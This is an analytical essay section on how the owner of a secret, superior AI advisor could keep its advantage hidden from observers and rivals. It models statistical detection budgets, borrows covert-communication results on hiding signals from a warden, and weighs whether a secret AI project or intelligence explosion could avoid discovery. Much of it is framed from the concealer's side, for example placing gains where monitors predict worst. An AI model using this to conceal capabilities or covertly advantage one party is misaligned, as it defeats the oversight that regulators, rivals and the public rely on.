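Suppose the advisor picks the best of 1,000 human plans and a rival's AI picks the best of 100. The advisor's pick is worth 3.24 standard deviations more than an average plan, and the rival's is worth 2.51 more, according to the earlier best-of-n table. Rivals' use of AI therefore cuts the owner's lead per decision from 3.24 standard deviations to 0.73. If both systems' predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the results, the lead falls from 1.62 to 0.37.

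Some owners would hardly notice. In the factory example, the best of 1,000 plans still earns about $16.5 million, however well rivals run their own factories, at least until competition lowers prices. But a trader, a candidate or a bidder has to beat somebody. With perfect foresight and one rival, the owner has the better plan 1,000 times in 1,100, or 91% of the time, because the best of all 1,100 drafts is equally likely to be any of them. Against ten such rivals in a contest with a single winner, the owner's chance is only 50%, since the rivals have 1,000 drafts between them. Ten rivals without AI would have left the owner a 99% chance. (If all ten rivals use the same public model, their drafts may be so alike that they count as little more than one rival.)

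Rivals' advice also makes the advisor harder to detect, because excellent plans become normal. An observer who can rank every plan gets 5.9 nats of evidence, on average, from a best-of-1,000 plan when the alternative is a typical human plan. When the alternative is the best of 100, the evidence is only

ln(1,000/100) − 1 + 100/1,000 = 1.4 nats.

Competitors' AI also makes the owner's advantage slower to show in the record. With a foresight correlation of 0.5, an owner who uses the advisor for every decision reaches a z-score of 3 after about four decisions if competitors have no AI, and after about 50 if they use the best of 100 plans. The owner loses most of the lead but has much longer to benefit from the rest before the record reaches that score.

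### Less noise to hide in

The z-score compares the owner's gain with the variation the observer can't explain. The earlier sections mostly treated all of that variation as luck, but an AI that knows a factory's orders, the local weather and the price of materials can predict some of it. If it predicts a share s of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the hidden gain over n decisions falls from z√n to z√(n(1 − s)).

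Engineers have studied a radio warden with this kind of advantage. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give the warden everything about the public part of a transmission that it is physically possible to obtain, such as its timing, its protocol and measurements of the channel. The warden estimates the public signal, subtracts it and tests the remainder. That remainder contains the noise of the warden's receiver, with variance σ_W², and the error in the subtraction, with variance σ_e². Over n uses of the channel, the longest message that stays within a budget of δ nats approaches

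(σ_W² + σ_e²) / (σ_B² × ln 2) × √(nδ) bits,

where σ_B² is the variance of the recipient's noise. Better subtraction shortens the message, but the message still grows as √n. In some of their numerical examples, the subtraction error has the same variance as the warden's receiver noise, which doubles what the sender can hide. With a budget of 1 nat and a recipient who has half the warden's receiver noise, that is about 5,800 bits over a million uses, compared with 2,900 if the subtraction were perfect.

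The length of the message is proportional to the leftover variance, whereas the owner's hidden gain is proportional to the leftover standard deviation. They differ because a hidden radio signal makes the output vary more, while the owner's gain moves the average. The warden therefore compares the signal's power with the leftover variance, and the observer compares the shift in the average with the leftover standard deviation. The table shows both for a range of predictions, with the owner at z = 1 over 1,000 decisions.

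| Share of variance the observer predicts | Owner's hidden gain (standard deviations) | Length of hidden radio message |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 100% |
| 50% | 22 | 50% |
| 75% | 16 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 99% | 3.2 | 1% |

An observer's predictions therefore hurt the owner less than they hurt a radio sender. The observer's AI has to predict three quarters of the variance to halve the hidden gain, and in many fields much of that variance is luck that no AI can predict.

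The advisor could also help most where the observer's AI predicts worst. Ahmadi and colleagues found that a sender facing uneven noise should make the signal's power proportional to the square of the leftover variance. For an owner, the best improvement is proportional to the leftover variance itself. Suppose the observer predicts 99% of the variance in 900 decisions and none of it in the other 100. The hidden gain is then 10.4 standard deviations, of which 9.6 come from the 100 unpredictable decisions.

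As in the earlier radio results, the radio theorem's square-root limit may fail if the warden is unsure how large the leftover variance is. The theorem also requires that the subtraction not remove any of the hidden signal. An observer's AI could break this second condition if it learned what is normal for the owner from years in which the advisor was already helping, because it would count the help as part of the owner's ability.

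Over a long record, an observer gains more from a better estimate of the owner's ability than from better predictions of luck. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions with the baseline uncertain by 0.05, predicting half the variance would lower the hidden gain only from 5,010 standard deviations to 5,005. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 would lower it to about 1,050. An AI might reduce some of that uncertainty by reading the owner's old reports and comparing the owner with thousands of similar people, but if the owner has no results from before the advisor arrived, the AI can't supply them.

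### Judging plans that already exist

Unlike the advisor, an observer who examines a finished plan may know how events turned out, and can spend months on a decision that the advisor's owner made in a day. In chess, observers also have engines as strong as the cheat's, but even a judge weaker than the advisor can learn something from each plan.

Suppose the advisor always supplies the best of 100 human plans and the observer's AI scores each one. The observer knows how typical human plans score. The table shows roughly how much evidence each plan provides for different correlations between the AI's scores and the advisor's ranking. The last column gives the number of plans needed for 4.5 nats, the average evidence in a record with a z-score of 3.

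| Correlation with the advisor's ranking | Evidence per plan (nats) | Plans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2 |

If the advisor's predictions correlate at 0.5 with results, the result of a plan also provides about 0.8 nats. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore as informative as waiting to see whether the plan works, and the observer can use the judge on plans whose results are still years away.

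Whether an AI weaker than the advisor could reach such a correlation depends on the field, and mathematics is the most favorable. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model also translated its proof into code for Lean, a program that checks each step, and that OpenAI's paper included a formal proof too. A program like Lean can check a proof without the ability needed to produce it.

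Even in mathematics, judging a result isn't entirely mechanical, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. AI models made that comparison for another of Anthropic's results, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but an observer trying to detect an AI advisor also needs to know how likely a human was to find the proof, which Lean can't establish.

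A rival who obtained one of the owner's plans might reconstruct the insight behind it, and then copy the plan whether or not an advisor wrote it. Software security offers a comparable case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model studied security patches for Firefox that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The patches pointed to flaws that the model might not have found unaided.

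Business and political plans are harder to judge. In an October issue of the same newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report how six leading models did on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The best closed models (those that only their developers can run) were strongest at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They fell short on open-ended tasks that called for broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment and interpreting the results. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. An observer who relies on an open-weight model to judge a merger today would probably be nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

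Hindsight can also mislead a judge. A plan that succeeded looks wiser than it did at the time, so an AI that knows the outcome may mistake the owner's luck for foresight. A fairer test would give the AI only the information the owner had at the time, ask it to write many plans as a capable person would, and count how often something like the owner's plan appears. This works only if the AI imitates people well, including people who now use AI.

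AI also makes investigation easier. In the earlier example of screening 10,000 companies, the test flagged 100 or so. Few investigators would have the time or money to trace the directors, lenders and suppliers of all of them, but an AI could do much of that work. The links it found would let the observer pool results that the owner had meant to keep apart.

### How far behind rivals are

The easiest gap to measure is between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which any rival can use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the main open-weight releases since 2024 were two to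 six months behind when they came out.

Other measurements vary with the subject and the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in overall capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model at about the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier, though some scores rest on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

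Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public data but by eight to ten months on those with private data. A secret owner's problems would be new to every model, so the longer lag is probably the better guide.

These figures all compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. If an owner had a model that far ahead of the public ones, and the lags added up, rivals would trail by roughly the following amounts.

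| Rival's AI | Source of the public lag | Months behind public models | Months behind the hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public closed model | – | 0 | 3–9 |
| Best open-weight model, overall | Raschka | 3 | 6–12 |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | Mantell and Stewart | 6–7 | 9–16 |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 | 11–19 |

Nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into standard deviations of plan quality, but a few months can matter a great deal. In the video game Slay the Spire, which requires long sequences of decisions, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. At the hardest difficulty, the two best models still won only 17% and 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. A six-month lead would therefore have been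 decisive at the basic difficulty but worth much less at the hardest.

A rival whose AI is nine months behind the owner's keeps making worse decisions than the owner, but the lag only delays a competent inspection of the owner's old plans. Nine months after the advisor writes a plan, the rival has a model as strong as the advisor was when it wrote it, and the owner can't go back and change the plan.

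Rivals that develop leading models of their own may be much closer. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google DeepMind's best scored 166. Epoch equates a gap of about eight points with four months, so three points would be about six weeks. But leads can reopen quickly, and a month later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

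Recent discoveries suggest that the laboratories' unreleased models are close as well. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared about four hours apart. 张 reports that they shared some ideas but differed at key steps, and that Anthropic's came from an internal research model. On October 26, both companies had announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. In December, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

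These cases are strong evidence against an owner's expectation of being the only one with such abilities, but weaker evidence about how long the owner's lead would be. The companies may have timed their announcements in response to each other, and a proof published four hours after another could have been ready weeks before or after the other was. The companies are deliberately withholding exactly when they found the cryptographic weaknesses. The sample is also biased, because outsiders can count the discoveries that two laboratories announced but not those that one laboratory made and kept to itself.

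The cryptographic weaknesses also show how a rival's discovery can end an advantage that the rival never detected. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027. If a secret owner had found the same weaknesses first, it could no longer exploit them in those systems after the move, even if nobody ever suspected it knew about them.

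### Whether the project itself could stay secret

A rival who learns directly that the advisor exists doesn't need to test plans or results. Writers on secret AI projects disagree about how likely such a discovery is. They mostly discuss a company hiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI. Hiding a finished advisor poses much the same problem, though the owner has more to hide if they also have to build it.

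Kokotajlo thinks secrecy from the public is feasible. Only a few teams, company leaders and security staff would know what the newest systems could do, and AI would do much of the research that once needed more people. Company leaders would have reasons to stay quiet, including fear of public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. Kokotajlo allows that secrecy would be harder if training required millions of interactions with customers.

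*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why AI workers keep secrets better than people. They can't leave the building, and their employer can record everything they write and easily erase their memories. A very small group of scientists could direct thousands of them. The company could move its other staff to different projects to avoid a sudden wave of departures that would attract attention.

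A secret is much less likely to last when more people know it. If each person who knows it has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others, a secret shared by 300 people has a 5% chance of lasting a year. With 30 people, the chance is 74% for one year and 22% for five years. With five people, the chance of lasting five years is 78%.

The same post lists reasons an intelligence explosion might not stay secret. Large data centers are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity, employees may talk, foreign intelligence services may find out, and companies that raise billions of dollars usually have to show investors what they have built. Its author replies that data centers for internal research look very similar to those that serve customers, and that companies would finish most of the construction before the explosion began. An employee who announced it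 might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. The author concludes that a secret explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

The reply is persuasive about computing sites if a company already has them. Bogaart and colleagues report Epoch's estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Outsiders can therefore follow chips to a country and sometimes to a building, but they can't tell from that which model is running there or who is asking it for advice. An unknown group that suddenly acquired a large data center would have much more to explain.

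Money is a more serious obstacle than the post suggests. The post assumes a mid-range cost of $10 billion to $100 billion for an intelligence explosion, and suggests a company could raise some of it by selling weaker models or by competing in a field such as quantitative finance. Selling weaker models is ordinary business, but secret trading profits have to fit within the detection budget. At z = 1 with a known baseline, an owner could hide $10 billion of extra profit only in a business where luck alone commonly moves the total by $10 billion.

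Those who think an AI project could be kept secret concede the most about espionage. Kokotajlo expects China's leaders to find out about an American project whether or not the American public does, and points to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base the deterrence part of their proposal on states detecting each other's projects through intelligence operations and sabotaging the dangerous ones. But they also count surveillance of rival AI projects among the problems with no clear technical solution.

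Kokotajlo also expects the leaders of such a project to tell the White House, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. So a few government officials and some foreign spies would plausibly know about even a secret project. That level of secrecy could be enough for an owner whose rivals are hedge funds or opposition politicians, but not for one whose main rival is a state with a good intelligence service.

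A leak can hurt the owner even if it convinces no one. By the calculation in the previous section, a rumor that raises a rival's initial suspicion from 1% to 30% reduces the owner's possible gain by about a third. It also gives the rival a reason to have its AI examine this owner's old plans instead of everyone's.

### When the gap closes, persists or widens

The gap is most likely to close when a rival has unreleased models of similar strength, which at present means another leading AI company or a government with access to one. The gap also tends to narrow among plans that look human. Choosing from 1,000 drafts when a rival has 100 makes the best draft 0.73 standard deviations better than the rival's, but choosing from a million when the rival has 100,000 makes it only 0.48 better. An owner with far greater raw ability could have only slightly better plans among those that the plausibility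 constraint allows.

Luck limits the lead in a similar way. Suppose no predictions in a field can correlate with results above 0.3, and the rival's AI already reaches 0.25. If both sides choose among 100 drafts, the owner's lead is at most 0.13 standard deviations per decision, however much more intelligent the advisor is.

A rival that depends on open-weight models will probably remain some months behind, as the leading open-weight models have since 2024. The owner would keep a lead on current decisions, which matters most where acting a few months early brings a lasting benefit, such as a patent or a controlling stake in a company. But the owner should expect rivals to reexamine each plan within a year or two, using AI as good as the one that wrote it. A patent would survive that inspection more easily than a network of 25 companies whose owner still needs to stay hidden.

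The gap could widen even if the lag in months stayed the same because, as Patel argued about unreleased models, a few months bring more progress when development speeds up. It would widen further if the owner used the advisor to design its successor while rivals lacked the chips to do the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may also pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A secret advisor's only user is its owner, so public companies would have that advantage and could overtake the advisor.

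To widen the lead, an owner therefore has to keep training better models, which takes chips, electricity and staff that rivals can look for. The owner is much harder to find if they only run a copy of a finished model, but their lead then shrinks with each new model that rivals obtain.
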